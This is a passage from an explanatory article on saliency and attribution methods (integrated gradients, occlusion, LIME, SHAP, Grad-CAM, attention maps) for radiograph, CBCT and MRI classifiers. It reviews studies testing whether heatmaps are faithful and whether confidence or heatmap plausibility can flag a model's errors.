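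IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

*F* is the network's output, *x* is the image, *x*′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the image). In the simple example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change in *x*, which is 2, gives 1, so the method attributes the full output to *x*.

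The values for all the pixels add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), the difference between the outputs for the image and for the baseline. This property, called completeness, lets the user check the calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct value, and they recommend using more steps if it is further off.

Integrated gradients estimates how much each pixel contributed to the difference between the network's score for the image and its score for a baseline image, so the result depends heavily on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for photographs of objects and advise checking that the network scores the baseline near zero. Black suits radiographs less well, because caries, periapical lesions and the air of a pneumothorax are dark. The formula multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the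 baseline, so with a black baseline, a black pixel always gets zero, however much the network relied on it.

An alternative is to average over many baselines. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that with random baselines, the values add up to the output for the image minus the average output for the baselines. If the baselines were radiographs of healthy teeth, the map would show what distinguishes this tooth from them, which is closer to what a dentist wants to know.

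The straight path is also a choice. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that no other single path always treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, but shows that other sets of conditions do single out the method. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) points out that other paths also keep completeness, so a map isn't the only correct one just because its values add up to the right total.

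### Occlusion, LIME and SHAP

Three other methods hide parts of the image and record what happens to the output. Suppose that a crop of a tooth contains a dark patch and the edge of a filling, and that a caries classifier gives these scores when one or both are hidden:

| Visible in the crop | Class score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Dark patch and filling edge | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| Dark patch only | 2.0 | 0.88 |
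| Filling edge only | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| Neither | −2.0 | 0.12 |

**Occlusion** covers one part of an image at a time. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a gray square across photographs and mapped the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply and the network's top answer became "tennis ball", because the picture also contained a ball.

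Occlusion measures how much the output changes when one part of the image is covered and the rest stays the same. In the table, covering the dark patch lowers the score by only 0.4, and covering the filling edge by only 0.2. Both look unimportant because each is almost enough on its own to produce a high score. Something similar could happen on a chest radiograph with two nodules, where covering either one leaves the other visible.

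The user chooses the size of the occluding square, the distance it moves and what to fill it with. A square smaller than the lesion may never hide enough of it to change the network's output, while a large square gives a blurry map. Moving a 32-pixel square over a 320-pixel image in steps of 32 pixels takes 100 runs of the network, and steps of 8 pixels take 1,369.

The fill matters because, as Sundararajan and colleagues warn, an unnatural image can lower the score on its own. The network might even score a gray square in a dark lung as a consolidation. But occlusion needs no access to the weights, so an outsider could use it on any product that shows its scores.

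**LIME** (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) hides many parts at once, in random combinations. The software divides the image into segments of similar pixels, called superpixels, and creates hundreds of copies with different segments hidden. It then fits a simple formula that predicts the score from which segments are visible:

predicted score = β₀ + β₁*s*₁ + β₂*s*₂ + … + βₙ*s*ₙ

Each *s* is 1 if the segment is visible and 0 if hidden, and the heatmap shows the β values. So LIME explains a simpler model that approximates the network on altered copies of this one image. The explanation can be misleading if the approximation is poor.

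LIME usually gives more weight to copies closer to the original, and the weighting can change the result a great deal. If all four rows of the table have equal weight, the best fit gives 2.2 for the dark patch and 2.0 for the filling edge. If the copy with both hidden has no weight, it gives 0.4 and 0.2, the same as occlusion.

The user also chooses the segments, the number of copies and what replaces the hidden segments. Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 copies per explanation and replaced hidden segments with zeros. Because the combinations of hidden segments are random, a second run can give a somewhat different map.

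**SHAP** (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a shared gain among players. It reveals the parts of the image one at a time, records how much each part changes the score, and averages those changes over every possible order. Revealing the dark patch in the table first raises the score by 4.0, from −2.0 to 2.0. Revealing it second raises the score by 0.4, from 1.8 to 2.2. Its SHAP value is the average of 4.0 and 0.4, which is 2.2. The filling edge raises the score by 3.8 if revealed first and 0.2 if revealed second, so its SHAP value is 2.0. The two values add up to 4.2, the difference between the score with both parts visible and the score with neither.

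SHAP takes the difference between the model's output for this image and its output for a hidden or average one, and divides that difference among the parts of this image. The SHAP values are more useful than the occlusion values to the dentist examining this tooth, because they show that the filling edge alone could have produced the flag.

It isn't always clear which way of dividing credit among inputs is better. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input because it is smaller along the whole path from the baseline, and the Shapley rule gives each input half. The researchers call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

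There are *n*! ways to order *n* parts, far too many to compute for an image, so SHAP software approximates. Chapagai and colleagues used expected gradients, which is essentially integrated gradients with random baselines. They drew the baselines from 50 NIH radiographs and took 100 samples per explanation. The choice of these radiographs matters as much as the choice of baseline does for integrated gradients.

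LIME and SHAP required so much computation that Chapagai and colleagues used them on at most 500 radiographs per site. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass, which helps explain its popularity.

### Transformers and attention maps

The vision transformer that Chapagai and colleagues trained divides a 320-pixel radiograph into a 20-by-20 grid of patches. It represents each patch as a token, a list of 768 numbers. An extra token, the class token, gathers information from the patches, and the network computes all 14 class scores from this token alone.

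Attention layers mix information between the tokens, using an attention weight for each pair:

*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ/√*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₘ/√*d*)

Here *q*ᵢ and *k*ⱼ are lists of *d* numbers that the network derives from tokens *i* and *j*, and the sum runs over all tokens. The weights for token *i* add up to 1 and determine how much each token contributes to token *i*. An attention map typically shows the class token's weights for the 400 patches.

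Such a map shows where the class token got its information in one layer, but not how that information affected the score. A patch with a large weight may have lowered the probability of disease. In a network like this one, the map is also the same for all 14 findings, because the weights don't depend on which finding the user asks about. A map presented as an explanation for pneumonia could therefore be highlighting patches that mattered for an enlarged heart.

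The user has to choose a layer and decide how to combine the sets of attention weights that each layer computes in parallel. Sundararajan and colleagues caution that attention is only one of several routes from input to output in an older type of language network. Transformers also have other routes, and by the last layer a token contains information from many other patches.

Grad-CAM needs some adjustment for transformers. The software can treat each of the 768 numbers as a feature map with 20 by 20 cells. For the whole bitewing, each cell would then cover about 2 mm by 1.6 mm, half the width and half the height of a DenseNet-121 cell. But the class-score identity no longer holds, because the network doesn't average the patches to get its score.

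The choice of layer also matters more with transformers. Chapagai and colleagues used the tokens that enter the last attention layer. The gradients for the patch tokens leaving that layer would all have been zero, because the patches can no longer affect the class token after that point. Even with a suitable layer, their maps were often nearly uniform, so they relied on LIME and SHAP for the transformer. These two methods, like occlusion and integrated gradients, work on transformers without changes.

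### CBCT volumes

For a CBCT scan, the formulas stay the same, but the cells become three-dimensional blocks. In *Deep Learning Analysis of CBCT Images for Periodontal Disease*, Burlea, Buzea and colleagues (2025) trained a 3D network to recognize periodontitis, which destroys the bone around the teeth. The network ends in average pooling and a linear layer, so the identity also holds for it, with *N* as the number of blocks in the volume.

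Resolution is a bigger problem in three dimensions because memory limits the size of the input. Burlea and colleagues started with scans that had slices 0.25 mm thick and covered a field of 16 by 10 cm. They cropped the scans around the dental arches and reduced them to 96 points in each direction. The usual version of their network, a 3D ResNet-18, shrinks two of the three directions to six blocks each. If the crop was 10 cm across, each block would be about 17 mm wide, which is wider than a molar. A heatmap that coarse could mark a region of the jaw but not the bone between two particular roots.

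Occlusion takes much longer in 3D. Ten positions in each direction mean 100 runs for a flat image and 1,000 for a volume.

Dentists usually scroll through a CBCT scan slice by slice, so it matters how the heatmap's colors are scaled. Burlea and colleagues scaled them once for each volume, so a slice without any red may still contain evidence for the disease if another slice has stronger evidence. If the software scaled each slice separately, nearly every slice would have a red area, even those that contributed almost nothing to the score.

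## Does a heatmap show what the model used?

Software can compute a heatmap correctly and still highlight an area that had little to do with the model's output. Researchers call a heatmap plausible if it looks right to an expert, and faithful if it reflects what drove the output. A red patch over a nodule is plausible, but a radiologist can't tell by eye whether it is faithful, because that depends on the network.

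Researchers mostly use four tests, and a pass means something different in each:

| Test | What the tester does | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | Compares the map with a lesion that experts have outlined | The map marks the disease, though the model may have used something else |
| Faithfulness | Covers the highlighted area and runs the model again | The highlighted area affects the output, though it may not be the disease |
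| Sensitivity to the weights | Replaces the trained weights with random ones and computes the map again | The map depends on what the network learned, though it may misrepresent it |
| Repeatability | Trains the network again and compares the two maps | The map is stable, possibly because it barely depends on the network |

### Does the map cover the lesion?

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight heatmap methods on two collections of chest radiographs, one for pneumothorax and one for pneumonia. The journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* published the study in 2021. The researchers treated each pixel of a map as a guess about whether that pixel belonged to the lesion. They summarized the guesses with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a map that highlights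 the whole lesion and nothing else:

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| One average map, the same for every film | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to outline or box the lesion | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Arun and colleagues averaged the experts' annotations into a single map, which shows only where the disease usually is and ignores the individual film. For pneumonia, this map still located the disease better than seven of the eight heatmap methods. A heatmap can therefore get a fair localization score without containing any information about the patient or the model.

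In the best-known comparison with radiologists, from 2022, Adriel Saporta and colleagues tested seven heatmap methods on ten chest findings (summarized in Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*). Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew separate outlines to provide a human score for comparison. All seven methods did worse than the radiologists overall.

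The best combination was Grad-CAM with a DenseNet-121. Its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 24% lower than the radiologists' (95% confidence interval 18% to 30%), and 76% lower for lung lesions. The gap was largest for small findings and complicated shapes. For atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation, however, the heatmaps overlapped more with the reference than the radiologists' outlines did.

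The coarse grid behind these maps probably explains part of the gap. The study measured overlap as the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a heatmap divides a film 40 cm square into a 10 by 10 grid, so each cell covers 16 cm². A round nodule 2 cm across has an area of about 3.1 cm². Even if the map highlights only the cell that contains the nodule, the overlap is 3.1/16, or about 0.2.

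A more lenient test counts a map as correct if its highest point falls on the finding. Chapagai and colleagues found that maps from a DenseNet-121 passed this test for 57.5% of 520 findings, compared with 88.8% for points that radiologists chose. Results can be much worse in three dimensions. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist conducted a blinded review of 150 Grad-CAM maps from a 3D network and judged that 37 highlighted a slice containing the lesion and none pointed to its core.

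These scores mean little without knowing how well a random map would do. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested 13 methods on 1,000 everyday photographs, where the main object often fills much of the frame. A random point landed inside the box around the object about 61% of the time. On a transformer called Swin-B, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map was inside the box for every photograph, yet only 51% of the map's intensity fell on the object. A random point would hit a lesion less often, because a lesion takes up less of a radiograph, but an uninformative map could still score well on an enlarged heart, which is large and always in about the same place.

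### Does covering the highlighted area change the output?

Suppose that a network gives a chest radiograph a class score of 2.0 for a nodule, a probability of 0.88, and the heatmap highlights a patch in the right lung. The tester covers this patch and runs the network again. For comparison, they also cover 100 random patches of the same size and shape, one at a time, elsewhere in the lungs. These are made-up results for two ways of filling the covered area:

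| Covered area | Class score with black fill | Class score with fill copied from nearby lung |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Highlighted patch | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Random patches, on average | 0.7 | 1.9 |

Covering the highlighted patch with black lowers the score by 1.5, but covering a random patch with black lowers it by 1.3. Most of the drop comes from the black square itself, because the training images had no black squares in the lungs, so the 1.5 drop alone is not strong evidence that the highlighted patch matters. With lung texture as the fill, the drops are 1.6 for the highlighted patch and 0.1 for the random one, so the content of the highlighted patch clearly matters.

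The tester should also compare the drop from the highlighted patch with the drop from each of the 100 random patches. If the highlighted patch were no more important than the others, it would have only a 1 in 101 chance of causing the largest drop. One radiograph can't validate a heatmap method, so the tester would repeat this on many films.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) found that the fill matters just as much in practice. Their transformer classified breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They covered the patches 5% at a time, starting with those ranked most important in the heatmap, and averaged the model's confidence over the whole sequence. A lower average means the important patches came earlier in the heatmap's ranking.

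With black fill, the average was 0.347 for Grad-CAM and 0.355 for patches in random order, so the heatmap looked hardly better than random order. The researchers then removed patches from the transformer's attention computation instead, so that the network didn't process them. With the same model and heatmaps, the averages were now 0.336 for Grad-CAM and 0.512 for random order.

The transformer classified only 57% of the 116 test scans correctly. Poolpol and colleagues argue that this doesn't invalidate the test, since a heatmap should show what a model uses even when the model performs poorly. But they can't say whether the same methods would do best on a stronger model.

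A more realistic edit removes the lesion itself. *Auditing Sybil* (2026) examines a model that predicts lung cancer risk from CT scans. The researchers digitally removed nodules from scans and inserted new ones, including several at different distances from the lung surface in the same patient. Such an edit changes one thing that a radiologist can name, and if the result looks like a real scan, it also avoids the problem with black squares.

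Selvaraju and colleagues, who invented Grad-CAM, also tested its faithfulness by comparing it with occlusion maps on 2,510 everyday photographs. The rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 would mean that both methods put all the areas in the same order. An older method, Guided Backpropagation, scored 0.168, and they concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than existing methods. A correlation of 0.254 is still weak, though some of the disagreement may be due to occlusion, which underestimates the importance of evidence that appears in two places.

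### The right spot and the wrong spot

A heatmap can highlight the right spot for reasons unrelated to what the model used. The average map in the study by Arun and colleagues highlighted the right area because it marked where pneumonia usually appears. Similarly, for an enlarged heart, a map that was always red in the middle of the chest would look right on nearly every film, even if the network was responding to pacemaker wires.

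The map's cells are also large enough for one to cover both the disease and a shortcut. If a red cell covers both decay and the edge of a filling, the dentist would reasonably assume that the decay was the reason for the flag.

A map that highlights the wrong area is harder to interpret. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026), two networks classified pituitary tumors with over 94% accuracy, but the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the tumor less than 13% of the time. The networks may have used something outside the tumor, or they may have used the tumor while Grad-CAM highlighted another area. According to the paper, its results can't establish whether features outside the tumor contributed.

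Saporta's team found the same problem with tubes and other devices on chest films. Their network detected these with an AUROC of 0.969, but the heatmap's highest point fell on the device only 35.5% of the time. I would suspect the heatmap first, because a tube is much narrower than a cell of the map and the highest point can easily land beside it. But the researchers point out that poor localization alone can't show whether the model or the heatmap method is at fault.

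Covering both places helps to find out. Suppose the heatmap in the example above highlights a patch 5 cm away from the nodule:

- If covering the patch lowers the score from 2.0 to 0.4 and covering the nodule leaves it at 1.9, the map is faithful and the model has a problem. It flagged a nodule because of something else.
- If covering the patch leaves the score at 1.9 and covering the nodule lowers it to 0.3, the model used the nodule and the map is wrong.
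- If both lower the score, the model used both places, and the map shows only part of the evidence.
- If neither does, each may be enough on its own to keep the score high. The tester would have to cover both at once.

A hospital usually can't do this with a commercial product that doesn't show its scores. So a clinician who sees red on an empty part of the lung can't tell whether to distrust the flag or the heatmap.

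### Does the map depend on what the network learned?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested a more basic requirement, that a heatmap explaining a trained network should change if the network loses what it learned. They replaced an image network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back until no learned weights were left, and recomputed the heatmaps at each stage.

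Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers randomized the network's layers. Guided Backpropagation, which computes gradients but discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map even with every layer randomized. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies this map by the Grad-CAM map.

The integrated gradients map for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's outline after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers. But the signs of the map's values, which show whether a pixel raised or lowered the score, stopped matching the original map almost immediately. Software that displays only the size of the values would hide this change.

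In a second experiment, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until the networks had memorized over 95% of the wrong labels. This training taught the networks nothing that would help them classify new images, but their Guided Backpropagation maps still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits.

Adebayo and colleagues found that such maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without any training. Because a nodule also has an edge, a method of this kind can draw a convincing ring around it on any radiograph, whatever the network does.

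Arun and colleagues repeated the weight test on their chest radiographs. They passed a method if its map changed at least as much as maps normally differ between two films. Five of the eight methods failed for pneumothorax and two for pneumonia. XRAI, which had localized best, failed for both, probably because it builds its maps from segments that follow the edges in the image, and these segments stay the same when the weights change.

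Guided Backpropagation passed in this study, although it had failed in the original one. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) suggests that the results differ because the outcome of the test depends on the images and the task. Ordinary gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed that paper's modified version of the test. So a pass on photographs of birds doesn't guarantee a pass on bitewings, and a vendor would need to run the test on the product's own network and type of image.

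Outsiders can't randomize the weights of a commercial product. *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* instead measures the correlation between changes in the prediction and changes in the map after subtle changes to the image. A map is uninformative if it stays the same when the prediction changes, and unreliable if it changes when the prediction stays the same. The researchers applied the measure to their own models and to a research prototype from a commercial vendor.

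### Would a retrained network give the same map?

Arun and colleagues trained the same type of network twice and compared the resulting heatmaps using a similarity index that is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no common structure. For pneumothorax, similarity ranged from 0.176 to 0.643 depending on the heatmap method, with SmoothGrad lowest and XRAI highest. Two separately trained networks that directly outlined the pneumothorax reached 0.976. For pneumonia, XRAI reached 0.836 and was slightly more repeatable than a network trained to draw boxes.

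*Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues, 2024) applied the same four criteria as Arun and colleagues to X-rays of the arm and hand showing fractures, arthritis and orthopedic hardware. The overlap between maps was 0.427 to 0.551 for retrained networks, depending on the method, and 0.250 to 0.502 for different types of network. The researchers compared both ranges with an average overlap of 0.613 for radiologists. Five methods passed the sensitivity test, but none met all four criteria.

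I would give repeatability less weight than the other tests. D'Amour and colleagues found that retrained copies of a network can be equally accurate and still process images differently. If the copies rely on different features, a faithful method should produce different maps. An edge detector would show perfect repeatability because it doesn't use the network. XRAI's good repeatability is less impressive because its maps hardly changed when the network's weights were randomized.

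Low repeatability still matters to users. If a vendor retrains its software and the red area on the same radiograph moves from the lesion to the shoulder while the probability stays the same, at least one of the two heatmaps is misleading about why the film is abnormal.

### Do the results carry over to transformers?

Much of the evidence about heatmaps comes from convolutional networks, and newer products may use transformers. Nishankar and colleagues compared one convolutional network with seven newer designs. On each network, they ranked ten heatmap methods by how often the heatmap's highest point fell inside the box around the object. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48), where 1 would mean the rankings were identical on every network. This is better than chance but too low to choose a method for one network based on results from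 another.

Grad-CAM fell the furthest, from first on the convolutional network, with 98% of its highest points inside the box, to last on EfficientViT-B2, with 55%. Random points scored 61%. The features in EfficientViT's last layer were spread more evenly over the image, so the map formed a sharp peak in the wrong place. The study used everyday photographs and networks of different sizes, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be on radiographs.

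On breast MRI, however, Grad-CAM was among the best methods for a transformer. Poolpol and colleagues measured scores of 0.336 for Grad-CAM, 0.407 for a map of the last layer's attention weights, and 0.512 for random order (lower is better). Part of Grad-CAM's advantage came from making a separate map for each diagnosis. When the researchers averaged its maps over the three diagnoses, its score rose to 0.475, not much better than random.

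*Seeing Isn't Always Believing* (Panboonyuen, 2026) compares Grad-CAM on four convolutional networks and a transformer, using 1,190 CT slices from 110 people. The paper defines measures of localization, faithfulness and consistency but reports no values for them, and its conclusions rest on ten example images judged by eye. The abstract states that Grad-CAM becomes much less faithful on the transformer, while the results section describes the transformer's maps as the most precise. Both claims could be true, since a precise map can be unfaithful, but the paper has no measurements to support either.

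### Can heatmaps help developers find shortcuts?

Defenders of heatmaps can accept most of these results. They argue that a developer doesn't need an exact map to notice that a network responds to a letter in the corner of the film. Saporta's team advise against using heatmaps to validate individual clinical decisions, but also write that developers have successfully used them to understand models.

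*Revisiting Sanity Checks* provides some experimental support for this. The researchers trained networks on images containing two objects, such as a shape and a handwritten digit, with labels that depended on only one of them. They therefore knew in advance which object the maps should highlight. The maps did highlight that object, and they looked clearly different from the maps of an untrained network.

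This is close to an ideal case for a heatmap because the two objects were in separate places and one of them fully determined the label. A left/right marker on a chest film is similar because it is small, far from the lungs and always visible. Many other shortcuts suit a heatmap less well. A chest tube lies right next to the pneumothorax it treats, so a coarse map would look the same whether the network used the tube or the air. The texture of an X-ray sensor covers the whole film. In the networks that recognized patients' race, removing any one part of the image made little difference, so there was no single place for a heatmap to highlight.

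Heatmaps can also suggest shortcuts that don't exist. Panboonyuen noticed that a DenseNet-161's heatmaps often highlighted the edges of the CT slices, and took this as a sign of shortcut learning. The suspicion is reasonable, and a developer could test it by blanking out the edges on every test slice, comparing the change in scores with the effect of covering other areas of the same size, and checking whether accuracy falls. Without this test, the highlighted edges could just as well come from Grad-CAM itself.

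The developer can tolerate a few false leads because this check takes little more than computing time. DeGrave and colleagues ran a similar check when they swapped the markers on COVID-19 films and compared the effect with that of 1,000 random patches. A radiologist with one patient's film and one heatmap has no comparable way to follow up a suspicious red area.

Clean heatmaps are weaker evidence than suspicious ones. If a developer looks through 500 heatmaps and sees red only over the lungs, a marker in the corner is less likely to be the model's main cue, provided the heatmap method has passed a masking test on this network. But the developer still learns almost nothing about whether the model uses sensor texture, exposure or a tube beside the lung.

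## Can any signal warn that a particular output is wrong?

A radiologist could manage without knowing what the network based its output on if the software warned them when that output was probably wrong. Researchers call this failure detection. The software ranks outputs by how likely they are to be wrong, without access to the correct answer for any patient. It can then send the most doubtful ones to a person or mark them on the screen.

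The simplest signal is the model's own confidence. Suppose the threshold for flagging a nodule is a probability of 0.20. The model flags both a film with a probability of 0.60 and one with a probability of 0.22. Researchers call the distance from the threshold the margin. Measured in class scores, the margin is ln(0.60/0.40) − ln(0.20/0.80) = 1.8 for the first film and 0.1 for the second.

Researchers measure how well a signal works with an AUROC for failure detection. This is the probability that the signal ranks a random correct output above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. It differs from the AUROC for finding disease. A model that makes few errors can still make them with high confidence, and then its margin gives no warning.

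### A test at three sites

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps warn of errors better than confidence does, particularly at a new hospital. They ran their NIH-trained DenseNet-121 and vision transformer on 21,834 other NIH films, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. They counted each combination of a film and a finding as one decision, for a total of 303,768 decisions per network. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were false, depending on the site and the network.

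The researchers needed a number for how plausible each heatmap looked. They used software to outline the lungs and heart, drew an envelope around them and widened it slightly. Then they computed what they call anatomical enrichment:

*E* = (share of the heatmap's total that falls inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the chest region covers)

If the chest region covers half the image and contains 80% of the heatmap's total, the enrichment is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. A heatmap spread evenly over the image has an enrichment of 1, and one that mostly highlights the corners has less than 1.

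Before the analysis, the researchers wrote down three hypotheses:

1. Heatmaps for the same finding are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital.
2. Heatmaps for correct flags are more concentrated on the chest than heatmaps for false flags.
3. Adding enrichment to the model's confidence improves failure detection at a new hospital.

The DenseNet's Grad-CAM maps became less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi. The transformer's maps became less concentrated for some findings and more concentrated for others. Heatmaps can change when a model is used at another hospital, but clinicians can't tell from the change whether the model's flags have become less reliable.

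For the third hypothesis, Chapagai and colleagues fitted a formula on half of the NIH test patients. It combined the margin with a second confidence signal, the agreement between the scores for a film and for its mirror image. They fitted it with and without enrichment, then tried both versions on the remaining NIH patients and at the other two sites. These are the DenseNet's AUROCs for telling correct flags from false ones:

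| Signal | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Enrichment | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Margin and mirror agreement | 0.646 | 0.625 | 0.669 |
| Margin, mirror agreement and enrichment | 0.648 | 0.616 | 0.646 |

Confidence predicted errors modestly well at every site. The transformer's margin scored 0.656 to 0.681, while its enrichment scored 0.522 to 0.536, close to chance. Adding enrichment to the formula improved prediction very little, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any site.

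Of every 100 flags that the DenseNet raised in Hanoi, about 57 were false. If a reader kept only the 50 with the largest margins, about 21 of those would be false, compared with about 25 for the 50 with the most plausible heatmaps and about 28 for 50 chosen at random. Even the largest-margin rule, the best of the three, would discard about 14 correct flags.

### Why plausible heatmaps did not help

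False flags also had heatmaps in the right place. At every site, the DenseNet's median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and false flags, and fewer than 3% of all flags had a value below 1. In a network like this one, the heatmap spreads the class score over the image, so a high score for a false nodule usually produces a bright spot somewhere in the chest.

Adding enrichment made the DenseNet's error detector worse in Hanoi. At NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong, so the formula gave them lower scores. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated heatmaps were more often correct, so the formula lowered scores it should have raised. When the researchers refitted the formula with labels from Hanoi, the sign of the concentration term reversed, but the gain was only 0.009 (confidence interval −0.008 to 0.024).

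The mix of findings probably explains much of this reversal. In Hanoi, the DenseNet's median enrichment was 1.94 for flags of an enlarged heart and 1.33 for flags of infiltration (a hazy area in the lung). If a hospital's enlarged-heart flags are usually right and its infiltration flags usually wrong, concentrated heatmaps will appear more often with correct flags, even if they don't help distinguish correct enlarged-heart flags from wrong ones. Consistent with this, the median AUROC of enrichment within individual findings was close to chance, at 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi.

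Enrichment can only detect a heatmap that highlights areas outside the chest. A radiologist might notice that the red area lies over the crossing of two ribs, but the map would still count as plausible by its enrichment score. Chapagai and colleagues did not test human readers, so they can't say how often that would happen. They also tested only this one summary of each map and suggest that others, such as disagreement between explanation methods, might behave differently.

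The NIH labels are another weakness because they come from the text of radiology reports, so some of the "false" flags at NIH are probably real findings that the reports left out. But radiologists labelled the Stanford and Hanoi films by consensus, and adding enrichment brought no clear gain there either.

### Missed findings

A warning attached to a flag can't help with disease that the model failed to flag. Under the NIH threshold, the DenseNet's sensitivity for edema fell from 42.4% to 0.8% at Stanford, where the model flagged one of the 121 films with edema instead of about 51.

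The margin can also rank unflagged findings, since a score just below the threshold is more suspicious than one far below it. The DenseNet's margin separated missed findings from correct negatives with an AUROC of 0.830 at NIH, 0.842 in Hanoi and 0.697 at Stanford. The transformer's margin fell to 0.585 at Stanford. An unsuitable threshold may have contributed to the lower Stanford figures, because the margin is the distance from that threshold. If all the scores for edema drop, a missed case can look like a confident negative. Re-tuning the thresholds on local films would address this.

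Missed findings are also rare compared with correct negatives. In Hanoi, the DenseNet left 34,828 decisions unflagged, of which 985 were missed findings. If a reader rechecked the least confident tenth of these decisions, at most 28% of the rechecks could turn up a missed finding, even if all 985 were in that tenth.

Enrichment was more useful here, but in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. Missed findings had more concentrated heatmaps than correct negatives, probably because the network had detected real evidence but not enough to pass the threshold. After refitting with local labels, adding enrichment raised the AUROC by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four combinations of network and external site. A hospital with enough labelled films to do this would probably benefit more from using them to correct the thresholds.

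### Benchmarks of other signals

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to plain confidence, but the results so far have been disappointing. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine signals on six collections of medical images, including 26,684 chest radiographs. No signal consistently did better than the probability the network assigned to its answer.

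That simple signal detected errors with an AUROC above 0.75 on every collection, higher than the 0.61 to 0.69 for flags in the three-site study. One likely reason is that Bernhardt and colleagues ranked all outputs together, including the many easy negatives. Even so, when they set the cut-off to send 20% of correct outputs to a person, the signal missed a large share of the errors on most collections.

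Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2023), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, also found that the simple probability did best overall. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) examined four biomedical tasks in which the test images differed from the training images, and none of the signals reliably prevented silent errors. This still seems to be true. Chapagai and colleagues cite a large evaluation by Steinmetz, Frouin and colleagues (2026) as evidence that no signal consistently beats simple baselines across tasks and types of shift.

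### Altered copies and ensembles

Test-time augmentation means running the network on slightly altered copies of the same image. If a film gets a probability of 0.62 and its mirror image gets 0.58, the output is stable. If the mirror image gets 0.31, the film's orientation affected the output, which deserves more suspicion.

In the three-site study, agreement between the model's outputs for a film and its mirror image was usually a weaker signal than the margin. For the DenseNet's flags, it was slightly better than the margin at Stanford (0.616 against 0.607) but no better than chance in Hanoi (0.489). Other alterations might work better. In *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*, Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025) propose selecting chest radiographs for a clinician's review according to how sensitive the model is to alterations of the image.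 They argue that calibration and the detection of unfamiliar images are both poor at catching subtle errors on ordinary films.

An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks. The software can average their probabilities, which often improves accuracy, and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Monte Carlo dropout, a variant that needs less computation, runs one network several times with random parts switched off. In the benchmark by Bernhardt and colleagues, ensembles of three networks classified images better than single networks but were not consistently better at detecting their own errors.

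More recent results also show small gains from ensembles. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) compared a single network with an ensemble of three for outlining tumors in 271 brain MRI cases. The ensemble raised the AUROC for detecting errors by 0.004 to 0.009. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* (2026) ranked endoscopy images by confidence and averaged the accuracy over different numbers of top-ranked images. On images with a different resolution, this average was 0.786 for an ensemble and 0.779 for a single network.

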